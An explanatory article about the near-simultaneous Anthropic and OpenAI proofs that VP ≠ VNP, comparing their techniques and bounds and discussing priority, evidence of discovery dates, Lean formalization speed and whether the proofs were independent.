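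Fortnow and Aaronson could be describing the same proof, although Fortnow doesn't mention compression and Aaronson doesn't mention a split into cases or a rank argument. The asymptotic spectrum is a theory of how much one can save by doing many copies of a task together, and such a saving is a compression.

The accounts disagree more on how similar the two papers are. Aaronson thinks their techniques look alike, "from what little I understand so far". 新智元 says the companies used different methods. 张 reports that some of the ideas are similar but some key steps differ, which fits the bounds best. The papers could share an outline but carry out the compression differently, and their arguments must differ in strength somewhere because they reach different exponents.

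### The natural proofs barrier

In 1994 Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained why so many attempts to prove lower bounds for Boolean circuits had failed. They noticed that the known proofs all contained a test for hard functions. The test ran reasonably fast when given the full table of a function's values, a good share of random functions passed it, and no function with small circuits did. They called such proofs natural.

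The problem comes from pseudorandom functions, which cryptography relies on. These have small circuits, but no fast test can tell them from random functions. A natural proof would contain such a test, one that random functions often pass and pseudorandom functions never do. So if pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a function needs more than polynomial-size circuits.

It is easy to run into this problem with a measure such as the rank of a coefficient table. The rank is quick to compute from the table, and a random table nearly always has full rank. It lacks only the third property, because the product (x₁ + y₁) … (xₙ + yₙ) has full rank and a tiny circuit. Razborov and Rudich's result suggests that a cleverer measure with the first two properties would also lack the third.

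Diagonalization can avoid the barrier because it builds one particular polynomial to differ from everything on a list, which doesn't require a test that random functions pass. In the outline above, the contradiction also depends on the permanent being complete for VNP, a property that a random polynomial lacks. Aaronson therefore thinks the diagonalization "should" let both proofs avoid the barrier. His caution is reasonable because the original barrier concerns Boolean functions. Researchers have proposed algebraic versions, but it is less clear than in the Boolean case whether small algebraic circuits can produce polynomials that look random enough.

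Diagonalization has a barrier of its own, called relativization. In 1975 Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay considered what would happen if every computer could consult an oracle, a device that answers certain questions in one step. Plain diagonalization arguments remain valid with any oracle. But the three found one oracle with which P = NP and another with which P ≠ NP, so no argument that works with every oracle can settle the question. Aaronson suspects there is something to say about how the new proofs get past an algebraic version of this barrier, but says he doesn't know what it is yet. The first reader to comment on his post asked whether an algebraic version exists.

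### Fields, border circuits and the Lean code

According to Aaronson, both bounds for the permanent hold over fields of characteristic other than 2. In characteristic 2, signs disappear and the permanent equals the determinant, so Anthropic uses the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial instead. This polynomial keeps only (n − 1)! of the permanent's n! products, or 6 of 24 for a 4×4 matrix, and leaving out the rest prevents it from becoming the determinant. It is complete for VNP over every field, so Anthropic's bound for it separates VP from VNP over every field. 新智元 doesn't attribute a polynomial for characteristic 2 to OpenAI.

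Anthropic's theorem does not give a Boolean lower bound, even over the smallest field of characteristic 2. This field contains only 0 and 1, and its multiplication is the AND gate and its addition is exclusive or, so an algebraic circuit over it looks like a Boolean circuit. But the algebraic circuit has to produce the right polynomial, while a Boolean circuit only has to produce the right values. For example, x² and x are different polynomials that have the same value at 0 and at 1, so a Boolean circuit can use one in place of the other. The theorem does not apply to circuits that do this.

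Both papers also cover border circuits, which only have to approximate the polynomial. A small example shows what approximation can gain. Suppose one wants to write x²y as a combination of cubes. Three cubes are enough:

x²y = ((x + y)³ − (x − y)³ − 2y³) / 6

Two are not enough for an exact answer, but they come as close as one likes:

((x + εy)³ − x³) / (3ε) = x²y + ε·xy² + (ε²/3)·y³

When ε = 0.001, the unwanted terms have coefficients 0.001 and about 0.0000003. These coefficients approach 0 as ε shrinks, but ε cannot be 0 because the formula divides by it.

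Approximation can also be more powerful than exact computation in richer models. *Burnside Problems for Matrix Semigroup Quotients with Applications to Border Complexity* (2026) constructs explicit polynomials that algebraic branching programs of a given width can approximate arbitrarily well but cannot compute exactly. These programs multiply a sequence of matrices, and their width is the size of the matrices. A lower bound for exact computation can therefore fail for approximation, but a lower bound for border circuits, which allow approximation, always applies to exact circuits too.

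新智元 reports that OpenAI's Lean code leaves out the border bound, but VP ≠ VNP requires only exact circuits, so the code still fully covers the conjecture. Errors in the border bound are more likely to go unnoticed. Buzzard notes in Xena that three of OpenAI's October papers, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

According to Faisal, Anthropic's paper includes results on the permanent, the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial and approximating circuits. He doesn't say which theorems the Lean files cover, so it isn't clear from his article whether they include the approximation result. If the two papers mean the same thing by approximation, Anthropic's approximation result implies OpenAI's border bound for the permanent, because Anthropic's exponent is higher.

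### Writing a permanent as a determinant

The new bounds also answer the question behind geometric complexity theory, which is how large a matrix B must be for its determinant to equal the permanent of an n×n matrix A. Each entry of B may be a constant plus multiples of A's entries. Bruno Grenet showed in 2011 that a matrix of size 2ⁿ − 1 is always enough, so a 7×7 determinant can express the 3×3 permanent. *The algebraic cost of a boolean sum* (2025) gives n²/2 as the best lower bound then known, and OpenAI's October paper raised it to a cubic bound.

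Suppose an m×m matrix B works. Computing its entries takes about m²n² operations, and computing its determinant without division takes about m⁴. Since m is at least n²/2, the determinant step dominates for large n, so the permanent has a circuit of size about m⁴. By Anthropic's theorem, this size must be at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). Taking the fourth root divides the exponent by 4, which the Ω absorbs, so m must also be at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))). The same steps with OpenAI's bound show that m must be at least exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))).

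If the constant in Anthropic's circuit bound is again set to 1, the new bound on m exceeds n³ only when log n is greater than 1,728. For smaller matrices, the cubic bound from October would remain better.

Mulmuley and Sohoni made a slightly stronger conjecture, that even approximating the permanent by determinants takes matrices of superpolynomial size. This follows from the border bounds by the same calculation, because a determinant that approximates the permanent gives a border circuit of size about m⁴. According to 新智元, mathematicians later proved that the tool Mulmuley and Sohoni had originally hoped to use could not give a superpolynomial bound.

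The table below puts the two papers side by side, starting with what they share.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Superpolynomial bound for the permanent | yes, outside characteristic 2 | yes, outside characteristic 2 |
| Compression followed by diagonalization | yes, according to Aaronson | yes, according to Aaronson |
| Geometric complexity theory | not used | not used |
| Bound for border circuits | yes | yes |
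| Lean proof for exact circuits | yes | yes |
| Size of the bound | exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) | exp(Ω((log n)^(5/4))) |
| Passes n^10, with constants set to 1 | at log n = 1,000 | at log n = 10,000 |
| Variant of Strassen's asymptotic spectrum | yes, according to Fortnow | not reported |
| Split into a rank case and a diagonalization case | yes, according to Fortnow | not reported |
| Characteristic 2 | covered by the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial | not reported |
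| Lean proof for border circuits | not reported | no |

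## Who was first

Going by the merge times, Anthropic published less than four hours before OpenAI. Nobody outside the two companies knows which model found its proof first. OpenAI dates its discovery to 6 November but has shown no evidence for this, and the reports on Anthropic's proof give no discovery date.

### OpenAI's date and Anthropic's missing one

The 6 November date, 17 days before the merge, comes from the update log in OpenAI's repository, which 新智元 paraphrases in Chinese. According to 新智元's paraphrase of the repository's README, OpenAI leaves it entirely to mathematicians to decide who was first.

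Even if the date is right, it may be the day the model first wrote down an argument or the day Lean accepted the finished proof. The difference matters because early versions can contain errors. Leech and colleagues found that OpenAI later withdrew or repaired some October proofs. If the model had a draft with a gap on 6 November and closed the gap on 20 November, most mathematicians would say it found the proof on 20 November.

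None of Fortnow, Aaronson, Faisal, 新智元 and 张 reports the day Claude found Anthropic's proof. The size of the Lean code doesn't help to estimate it, because at the speed at which Claude formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, it would have written the code for VP ≠ VNP in about an hour and a half. Anthropic could have had its proof for a few days or for months.

The order of discovery therefore remains open even if OpenAI's account is accurate. Anthropic was first if Claude found its proof on 5 November, but OpenAI was first if Claude found it on 7 November. Anthropic published first in either case.

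### Counting from publication

The simplest rule, that whoever publishes first has priority, favors Anthropic. Its great advantage is that anyone can apply it by comparing the two merge times, without trusting either company. People already behave as if this were the rule. 新智元 observes that everyone looks at the merge times first, and Computational Complexity presents the theorem simply as the Anthropic paper's result.

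The rule also gives companies a reason to publish, since they may lose the credit by waiting. While a proof stays secret, other people may spend months on a solved problem, and nobody else can build on the solution. If the date of a private proof counted, a company could keep its proof secret and still claim the credit once a rival published.

Mathematicians have asked for fast publication too. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton surveyed them in September, after OpenAI had announced many results without giving details. The group received more than 600 replies. In its recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), AGMAI asks AI laboratories to release significant results "as soon as possible". OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, its announcement of the October papers,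 that it has drawn on the group's advice.

Waiting seventeen days does not necessarily breach that advice, because AGMAI also wants laboratories to search the literature for related ideas, turn the model's output into a readable paper and formalize the proof as far as possible, which all takes time. But if formalization would cause an unacceptable delay, the group would rather laboratories publish the paper with a clear note on what Lean has checked so far. OpenAI could have done that at any time after 6 November if it had a complete proof by then.

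The rule's drawback is that the order of publication can depend on things unrelated to mathematics. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI announced its result right after the closing ceremony, while Google DeepMind waited until the following Monday. That gap doesn't show that OpenAI's model was days ahead. Anthropic's lead in November was much smaller, and one more round of proofreading could have reversed it.

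### Counting from discovery

In everyday language, and often among historians, the first person to discover something is the first to find it, whether or not they tell anyone. Isaac Newton worked out his calculus in 1665 and 1666, and Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz found his own version about ten years later. Leibniz published in 1684, while Newton didn't publish a treatise on it until 1704. Historians still accept that Newton had calculus first, and they credit both men because each found it independently.

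An unpublished discovery can therefore count, and OpenAI's claim depends on this principle. The company has also applied the principle when someone else benefited. In September, it believed, based on a rumor, that another team had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI says it offered "to recognize their priority in a joint announcement". Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) notes that the work was unpublished.

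But people can check Newton's claim, because his manuscripts survive and colleagues in London had read some of the work by 1669. The only evidence for 6 November is a line in a log that OpenAI controls. OpenAI published second, so it has an obvious interest in an earlier date. The date may still be true, and a false one would be risky because employees would know. Still, the claim needs more support than it would if OpenAI had nothing to gain from it.

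### Sharing the credit

A third possibility is to call the result a joint discovery, if neither proof drew on the other. Complexity theory has a well-known precedent. In 1987 Neil Immerman in the United States and Róbert Szelepcsényi, a student in Bratislava, solved a problem about memory that had been open since the 1960s. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) says that they worked independently.

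The problem can be stated as whether a given room in a maze can be reached from the entrance. A nondeterministic machine, which is able to guess, can easily confirm that a route exists by guessing it one step at a time, storing only its current position. Confirming that no route exists seems to require much more memory, because the machine would have to rule out every route. Immerman and Szelepcsényi both avoided this by counting the reachable rooms. Given that exactly 50 rooms are reachable, the machine can go through all the rooms in order, guessing which are reachable and finding a route to each of those. If it finds 50 and the given room is not among them, that room must be unreachable. The machine computes the number 50 itself by working out how many rooms lie within one step of the entrance, then two, and so on.

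The two men shared the 1995 Gödel Prize, the main award for papers in theoretical computer science. The prize recognized independent discovery, and nobody tried to divide it by who had finished a few weeks earlier. Both men had proved the same theorem with the same idea, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI have proved different bounds, so shared credit for VP ≠ VNP would still leave Anthropic with sole credit for the exponent 4/3.

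Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin were credited less equally. In 1971 Cook, working in Toronto, published the theorem that started the study of NP-complete problems. It states that a fast method for satisfiability, the problem of making a logical formula true, would yield fast methods for every problem in NP. Levin found a similar theorem independently in Moscow, lectured on it, and published it in 1973. For years most people in the West knew only Cook's paper. Its earlier and more visible publication helped him win the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, alone in 1982. Textbooks now usually call the result the Cook–Levin theorem because Levin discovered it independently, even though he published two years later.

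The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such cases are normal in science. He and Elinor Barber examined 264 discoveries that several people had made independently. Of these, 179 had two discoverers and two had nine. Merton suspected that many more go unnoticed because people drop a project when they learn that someone else has published the answer. If OpenAI had deleted its paper on the afternoon of 23 November, the public record would show only one discoverer.

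Merton had explained four years earlier why scientists still fight about priority. A discovery becomes common property once it is published, so recognition is almost the only thing its discoverer keeps. This explanation fits companies less well, because a company can also use a famous proof to advertise its models. AGMAI urges laboratories not to use mathematical results for marketing. Dividing the credit fairly between two companies is therefore less important than it was for Immerman and Szelepcsényi, whose careers depended on it.

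Aaronson already credits both companies with one earlier result, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which he calls "OpenAI's and Anthropic's". But when he derives what VP ≠ VNP implies about writing permanents as determinants, he gives only the version that follows from Anthropic's stronger bound. Other mathematicians who need a bound will probably also use Anthropic's, regardless of who had a proof on 6 November.

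AGMAI also wants a paper to cite whoever introduced any known idea used in its proof, even if the model came up with the idea by itself. Strassen's asymptotic spectrum is an obvious example in Anthropic's case.

### What evidence would settle it

The first two views disagree about whether an unpublished date can count if it can't be checked. The historical cases support accepting unpublished dates, but only with evidence, such as Newton's manuscripts and readers or Levin's audiences. Otherwise, any company could respond to a rival's proof by saying that it had found the same thing a month before. It seems best to treat Anthropic's earlier publication as a fact, and 6 November as OpenAI's claim until OpenAI supports that date with evidence.

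It could do so with dated logs of the model's prompts, drafts and Lean checks, which would also show whether "obtained" meant a draft or a finished proof. A company can easily alter logs on its own computers, so outsiders would want an auditor to compare them with records kept by someone else, such as a cloud provider's bills. AGMAI asks laboratories to publish the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning and the time it took. Neither company has disclosed these for VP ≠ VNP.

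The group also wants laboratories to deposit their results in repositories that no AI company controls and that record later changes. Such a repository would have given both papers an independent publication date, but it couldn't have confirmed an earlier discovery. OpenAI said in October that it was still exploring community-hosted alternatives to GitHub.

A witness would be more convincing than logs. If a mathematician from outside the company read the proof on 6 November, that person could say so now. But a witness may leak the proof, or at least the news that one exists, which can be enough to prompt a rival to work on the same problem.

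### Fixing a date without revealing the proof

Cryptography offers a way to prove the date without a witness. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, its hash. With the common function SHA-256, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a file from its hash or to find two files with the same one. OpenAI could have used this as follows:

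1. On 6 November, put the proof and a long random number into a file, compute its hash h, and post h in public.
2. On 23 November, publish the file.
3. Anyone can now compute the hash of the file and compare it with h.

If the two match, OpenAI had exactly this file when it posted h. Finding a different file later that matches h would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts. Before 23 November, readers could not have learned anything about the proof from h, not even which problem it solved. The random number prevented them from checking guesses. Without it, someone who suspected that the file contained only the words "VP ≠ VNP" could have hashed those words and compared the result with h.

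The date comes from where the company posts h, so the company has to choose a place whose records it can't change, such as a newspaper advertisement. For a team that works in Git, the first step takes hardly any work, because Git already identifies each commit by a hash that depends on the files and their history. The team can post only that hash and keep the repository private.

Scientists used to do something similar with anagrams. In 1676 Robert Hooke published the letters ceiiinosssttuv, and two years later he revealed that they stood for "ut tensio, sic vis", his law that the stretch of a spring is proportional to the force. An anagram is less reliable than a hash because its letters may spell more than one sentence. When Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn this way, Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a message about two moons of Mars.

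A hash proves only that the company had the file by the date it posted the hash. It doesn't show when the model found the proof or whether the proof is correct, though anyone can check correctness later if the file includes the Lean code. To establish who was first, both companies would need to have posted hashes early enough. A hash posted now would show only what a company has now. 新智元 mentions no early hash from either company.

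### From the first proof to the simplest

Some mathematicians would prefer to put less weight on who proved a result first. In October, 32 mathematicians met at Harvard to discuss how AI is changing their profession. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) concludes that mathematics must move away from "placing primary value on the first demonstration of a result", especially where AI tools can produce the argument with little work. It recommends rewarding whatever increases human understanding, including turning a verified AI proof into something people can read.

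The report also recommends that a paper using a result cite the source most helpful to its readers. For VP ≠ VNP, that could be a later exposition by someone who works for neither company. Hiring committees would give credit for partial progress and independent proofs, even where an AI result overlaps with them.

On 5 November, before either VP ≠ VNP paper was out, Quanta Magazine reported that races for priority already seemed to be giving way to a competition for "the shortest, simplest proof". Its example was OpenAI's Landau–Siegel proof. Ben Green of the University of Oxford developed a simpler version in conversations with OpenAI's model Astra, and the mathematician Terence Tao called it "particularly elegant". Green stated that "no human originality is claimed". Three others then used Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 to rework Green's version. One of them, the Cambridge undergraduate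 Kevin Barreto, wrote the three-page version. He said he had been aiming for more elementary methods and that the shorter length was a by-product.

This example only partly supports the Harvard group's view. Nobody disputed who had the first proof, so nobody had to give up a claim to priority. The people who simplified it also received credit by name, and readers could follow who had improved on whom. People were still competing, now to simplify the proof, and being the first to find a three-page proof may also turn out to matter.

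The companies evidently still care about being first, since OpenAI had no need to put 6 November in its log if the date made no difference. The Harvard group's argument is strongest when AI produces proofs with little work, and it isn't clear that this was true here. OpenAI reported that its October results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking on average, but VP ≠ VNP had been open for 47 years and may have taken far more.

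Still, the argument is convincing for the people who will use the theorem. They need to know why the permanent is hard, and they can't learn that from a merge time or a discovery date. It is also less clear which company is ahead on this measure. Anthropic has the stronger bound, and OpenAI has the shorter paper, though it is still ten times as long as Barreto's proof.

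## How independent the two proofs are

The two proofs may not be independent, although miho describes them as independently produced in a Czech report. OpenAI could have used the paper that Anthropic posted that afternoon, or either company could have heard about the other's work before the release. Even if the companies had no contact, both models could have taken their main ideas from the same publications.

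It is very unlikely that either company copied the other's proof on the day both were released. Nobody has published evidence on whether either knew about the other's proof in advance. Both models learned complexity theory from the same public literature, so the proofs almost certainly share some sources, but it isn't known how much of the new argument was already in that literature.

### The hours between the merges

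To copy Anthropic's proof after the merge, OpenAI would have had to find it, understand 70 pages, write 30 of its own and formalize them, all in 3 hours and 47 minutes. It may have had longer if people could read the "vp-vnp" branch before the merge.

OpenAI's theorem gives a weaker bound than Anthropic's, which is evidence that OpenAI did not copy the proof. Anyone working from Anthropic's paper would have had the stronger bound and no obvious reason to publish a weaker one. A copier might weaken the result to hide its origin, but would then lose the credit for the better bound.

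The Lean code also suggests that the proofs are independent. Anthropic's 73,000 lines were public too, and the quickest way to copy them would have been to have a model rewrite them. A rewrite would probably have been of similar length, but OpenAI's code is six times as long.

Another possible argument for independence is that nobody could write 440,000 lines of Lean in under four hours. This claim can be tested against Anthropic's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem.

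### How fast AI agents write Lean

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that Claude began the project in the early hours of 7 August 2026 and proved the theorem on 17 August. People occasionally commented on priorities, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Claude followed a known proof, a simplified version of Andrew Wiles's argument by Darmon, Diamond and Taylor. The run is a reasonable comparison because a model copying Anthropic's VP ≠ VNP paper would also have had a finished proof to follow.

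Dozens of Claude agents worked in parallel. In the first attempts, they soon lost track of the project's state and stopped cooperating effectively. According to Anthropic, the effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform from the research group of Tianyi Peng, who works at Anthropic and Columbia University. The agents chose what to prove next using Prove2Me's graph of theorem statements, which shows the statements each proof relies on.

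The result was 13 million lines in 11 days, or about 49,000 an hour. About 2.5 million of these lines were boilerplate that software had generated, and leaving them out lowers the rate to 40,000. The pace also rose during the run. The agents had proved a little over 10,000 theorems by the sixth day and about 30,000 by the eleventh. With an average of 440 lines per theorem, that makes roughly 73,000 lines an hour in the second half. The following is a rough calculation of how long OpenAI's 440,000 lines would take at each speed:

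| Speed | Lines per hour | Time for 440,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat average without boilerplate | 40,000 | 11 hours |
| Fermat average | 49,000 | 9 hours |
| Second half of the Fermat run | 73,000 | 6 hours |
| Speed needed to finish between the merges | 116,000 | 3 hours 47 minutes |

So OpenAI would have had to write Lean more than twice as fast as Claude did on average. That is fast but possible, because a company can run more agents. The Fermat project used about six billion output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes), or some 460 per line of Lean. At that ratio, 440,000 lines take about 200 million tokens. If we assume that an agent writes 100 tokens a second, about 150 agents could produce them between the merges, and OpenAI could certainly run that many. On the same assumption, the Fermat run had about 63 agents working at a time, which fits Anthropic's "dozens".

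More agents speed up only some parts of the work. Once someone has broken a proof into precise statements, many agents can prove them at the same time, even if some of the statements depend on others. But choosing the statements takes care. In the Fermat run, agents usually checked that a statement was true before others began to prove it, and they caught several false ones. A team in a hurry would have had to choose and check statements for a 70-page proof it had never seen before.

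Estimates of AI speed are also not very reliable. On the morning of the fifth day, the agents still planned to spend one to three weeks on the rest of the proof of a theorem of Barry Mazur's. They finished it at about 9:40 that evening. OpenAI's model may be faster or slower than Claude, and some of the 440,000 lines may have come from code OpenAI already had.

The calculation is therefore evidence, but not proof, that OpenAI had done most of its work before Anthropic's merge. The weaker bound is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how many agents OpenAI can run.

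A record showing that OpenAI's proof passed a Lean check before Anthropic's files became readable would rule out copying. If OpenAI has no such record, its network logs could show whether and when any employee or AI agent opened Anthropic's repository on 23 November. Evidence from OpenAI supporting the 6 November date would also rule out copying.

### Rumors and user data

Advance knowledge is harder to rule out, because OpenAI has acted on a rumor about Anthropic before. When OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result in September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had started the work after hearing that Anthropic's models had solved a major mathematical problem. According to Axios, he wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too."

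A rumor that another model had proved VP ≠ VNP would be useful even if it contained no mathematics. Before anyone had solved the problem, a company couldn't know whether a month of computing on it would lead anywhere, and the rumor would have made that investment look much safer. The second model could then have found its proof entirely on its own, although its company would not have attempted one without the first.

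Either company could have heard about the other's result. If OpenAI had its result on 6 November, Anthropic had 17 days to hear of it. If Claude found its proof earlier, OpenAI may have heard about that. According to 新智元, only the order of discovery has caused a stir about the two releases, and its account mentions no leak.

The Navier–Stokes case also raised the possibility that ideas can pass between researchers through a company's products. The rumor concerned unpublished work by the mathematicians Buckmaster and Alpöge, who had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI said it had not accessed their data while working on the proof, but it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped to improve its models. The company doesn't train on enterprise customers' inputs by default, but people with personal accounts have to opt out. Altman said the two approaches looked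 different once he could see the other team's work.

This route seems less likely for VP ≠ VNP, because few people could have typed the main idea into ChatGPT. Anthropic names no outside mathematician as a partner in the proof and says its staff only helped with the presentation.

To settle whether the proofs were independent, each company would have to disclose when it first gave the problem to a model, why it did so then, and what the prompts contained. A prompt that suggested compressing circuits would raise more doubt about independence than one that only stated the conjecture. Internal messages could show whether anyone had mentioned the other company's work, but a rumor passed on over lunch might leave no record, so the companies' files may never fully show what each knew about the other.

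### The OpenAI manuscript in Anthropic's bibliography

The one documented link between the two sides is a citation. 新智元 reports that one of the newest references in Anthropic's paper is to a manuscript that names OpenAI as its author, but it does not give the manuscript's title or say what Anthropic's paper uses it for. Two of OpenAI's earlier publications are obvious candidates for the manuscript.

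One is OpenAI's *Ten Advances in Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science*, a collection from around 1 August. Willison (2026) reports that an internal version of the model Astra found the ten results, and that OpenAI put the cost of each at under $2,000. The fifth result is that division-free circuits for the n×n permanent need on the order of n² log log n operations, and that formulas need size of order n⁴/log n. Aaronson wrote in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* that the circuit bound excited him more than the other results.

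OpenAI's circuit bound, n² log log n, is tiny compared with the November bounds. For n = 1,024 and logarithms to base 2, it is about 3.5 million. Strassen's older method gives n² log n, about 10.5 million, but for other polynomials with n² variables. If Strassen's method had given that bound for the permanent, OpenAI's would not have been an advance.

The other candidate is OpenAI's October paper, which gave the cubic bound for writing a permanent as a determinant. Anthropic's theorem improves on this bound for large matrices, and a paper normally cites the earlier results it improves on.

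A third possibility is that the manuscript is OpenAI's own proof of VP ≠ VNP, which would mean that Anthropic either had an advance copy or changed its bibliography after OpenAI's release. Nothing else points to this. 新智元 mentions the manuscript in the same passage as Valiant and Strassen, to illustrate how much both companies owe to earlier work, and would very likely have reported it if Anthropic had cited OpenAI's proof.

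If Anthropic's paper cites OpenAI only for the previous record, the proof would work without the citation. Someone may even have added it during a literature search after the proof was finished. But if a lemma in Anthropic's proof comes from the manuscript, part of the argument originated at OpenAI. The influence would then run from OpenAI to Anthropic, the opposite of what one would suspect from the order of the merges. It would also be legitimate, since OpenAI had published the work for others to use and Anthropic credited it.

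### The same bound twice

The two companies had proved the same result about the permanent once before. *A super-cubic lower bound for the formula size of the permanent*, the undated paper on Anthropic's website, gives the same n⁴/log n bound as OpenAI's August collection. The match is weak evidence of contact between the companies, because the method in Anthropic's paper leads to that bound almost automatically.

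As explained above, the method adds up a contribution from each block of the matrix, and no block can contribute more than about n². A block of k entries is also limited to about 2ᵏ, one for each subset of its entries. With n²/k blocks, the total is therefore at most of order

(n²/k) · min(2ᵏ, n²)

If the blocks have too few entries, 2ᵏ is too small, where k is the number of entries in a block. If they have too many, there are too few blocks. The best choice is k = 2 log₂ n, where 2ᵏ equals n², and it gives a total of order n⁴/log n. For n = 1,024, the best block has 20 entries, because 2²⁰ = 1,024². Two teams that both use this method, which goes back to Nechiporuk and Kalorkoti, will get n⁴/log n even if they work independently. If OpenAI used it too, the matching bounds are not evidence for or against contact between the teams.

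Diagonalization and Strassen's asymptotic spectrum had also been in print for decades before the November proofs, and researchers had already connected diagonalization to Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. *Iterated Lower Bound Formulas* (Santhanam and Tzameret, 2024) constructs a sequence of logical formulas and uses diagonalization to prove that the conjecture holds exactly when these formulas have no short proofs in a certain algebraic system. Neither company's paper is reported to rely on this work, but a model reading the literature could have found diagonalization combined with the conjecture there.

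Aaronson recognized the same general outline in both papers, a compression followed by a diagonalization. This is weak evidence of contact between the two projects, because a well-read model could arrive at that outline alone. A shared lemma that appears nowhere in the literature would be much stronger evidence.

### The unclonable encryption case

In July 2026 two teams proved the same result in quantum cryptography and submitted their papers 3 hours and 18 minutes apart. More is known about this case than about the VP ≠ VNP proofs, because the researchers told reporters how they worked.

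Unclonable encryption relies on the fact that nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state. Someone who intercepts an ordinary encrypted message can give copies to two people, who can both read it if the key later leaks. Unclonable encryption is meant to ensure that at most one of them can read it, no matter how the interceptor divides the quantum message. Anne Broadbent and Sébastien Lord introduced the modern framework in 2019, but the schemes known since then were either inefficient or secure only under unproven assumptions.

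If the message is a single bit, the two recipients can always agree on a guess beforehand, and both will be right half the time. The new papers describe efficient schemes and prove, without further assumptions, that no attack's success probability exceeds one-half by more than an exponentially small margin.

Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* traces both papers to one talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month, where Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Amit Sahai, a professor at UCLA, both heard the problem. Ragavan had tried to solve it a couple of years before and was surprised that it was still open. He gave the problem to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI system that coordinates four AI agents by default. He let the system work for two hours at a time, checked its progress and redirected it when necessary.

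Sahai worked with Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara. They used the same model, but inside a system built at UCLA in which AI models propose and criticize solutions. They submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time on 23 July, and Ragavan followed at 1:53 p.m. By Ragavan's count, the idea was then 15 days old. Both papers credit the model with the main ideas.

Neither team knew about the other, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*. Ragavan sent his proof that day to Yao-Ting Lin, a friend of his and a doctoral student of Ananth's. Lin couldn't look at it because he was in a meeting with Ananth, where he heard about another proof of the same result. He put the teams in touch before either paper was public, and they have since discussed merging the papers.

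Both papers also trace back to the same earlier work. Shortly before posting, Ananth remembered seeing the model's scheme elsewhere. Broadbent and several colleagues had published essentially the same construction earlier that year. *When Two Cryptographers Independently Confirm a Break, Ask Which Model They Used* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that the earlier paper had proved security only in restricted cases and given numerical evidence for the rest. Ananth and Sahai proved the general bound that Broadbent's group had conjectured. According to Ragavan, his own version resembles theirs without being the same, and his methods leave the conjecture of Broadbent's group open. Broadbent told Scientific American that it felt as if researchers had handed the AI the result "on a silver platter".

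By the usual standard, the two teams were independent, because neither saw the other's proof or knew that it existed. But both got the problem from the same talk and the main ideas from the same model, and a closely related scheme had already been published.

### Two models instead of one

Ivezic, a security consultant, concludes from this that, more generally, two experts who both ask the same model may share its blind spots without realizing it. People trust a result more when two experts reach it separately, because the experts are unlikely to make the same mistake. In April 2024, for example, Yilei Chen announced a quantum algorithm that threatened new encryption standards, and within eight days Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had each found the same bug in it.

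Ivezic considers two objections. The first is that using a model in different ways might make the results independent. Ivezic replies that in the encryption case two very different workflows led to much the same proof on the same day, but concedes that this may only mean the problem has one natural solution. The second objection is that human experts were never fully independent either, since they read the same papers and often had the same teachers. Ivezic replies that people with similar training still make different mistakes, whereas two copies of a model may make the same one.

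For VP ≠ VNP, shared mistakes are hardly a concern, because Lean's kernel checks every step and has nothing in common with either model. What matters here is where the ideas came from, and in that respect the two cases differ in several ways:

| | Unclonable encryption | VP ≠ VNP |
|---|---|---|
| Time between the papers | 3 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 47 minutes |
| Model | the same one for both papers | one from each company |
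| Reason for starting | one talk that both teams heard | not disclosed |
| Results | closely related schemes with the same guarantee | same conjecture, different bounds |
| Knowledge of the other team | none, according to UCSB | not disclosed |
| Account of how the model worked | from both teams | from neither company |

The two proofs of VP ≠ VNP are more independent than if one model had produced both. Anthropic and OpenAI train their models separately, so a quirk of one model's reasoning cannot explain both proofs. Much of their training data is the same, and each model can draw on what the other company publishes. But even if both models found the proof in the literature, each would still have had to judge it correct.

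However, the encryption researchers could say what they had heard and when. No one at Anthropic or OpenAI has given a comparable account. The VP ≠ VNP proofs may well be the more independent pair, but there is less evidence of their independence.

### Comparing the key lemmas

Both papers are public, so mathematicians can study how much their ideas overlap without help from the companies. Zhang doesn't name the key steps that differ, so a detailed comparison would have to identify them.

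We can't tell from the different exponents how independent the proofs are. Suppose, for illustration, that a proof gives the bound nˢ for every s with s³ ≤ log n. Taking the largest possible s, (log n)^(1/3), gives exp((log n)^(4/3)), which has Anthropic's exponent. If a less efficient version of one step requires s⁴ ≤ log n instead, the bound drops to exp((log n)^(5/4)), which has OpenAI's exponent. Two papers with these bounds could therefore differ in only one estimate, or they could have nothing in common beyond the outline.

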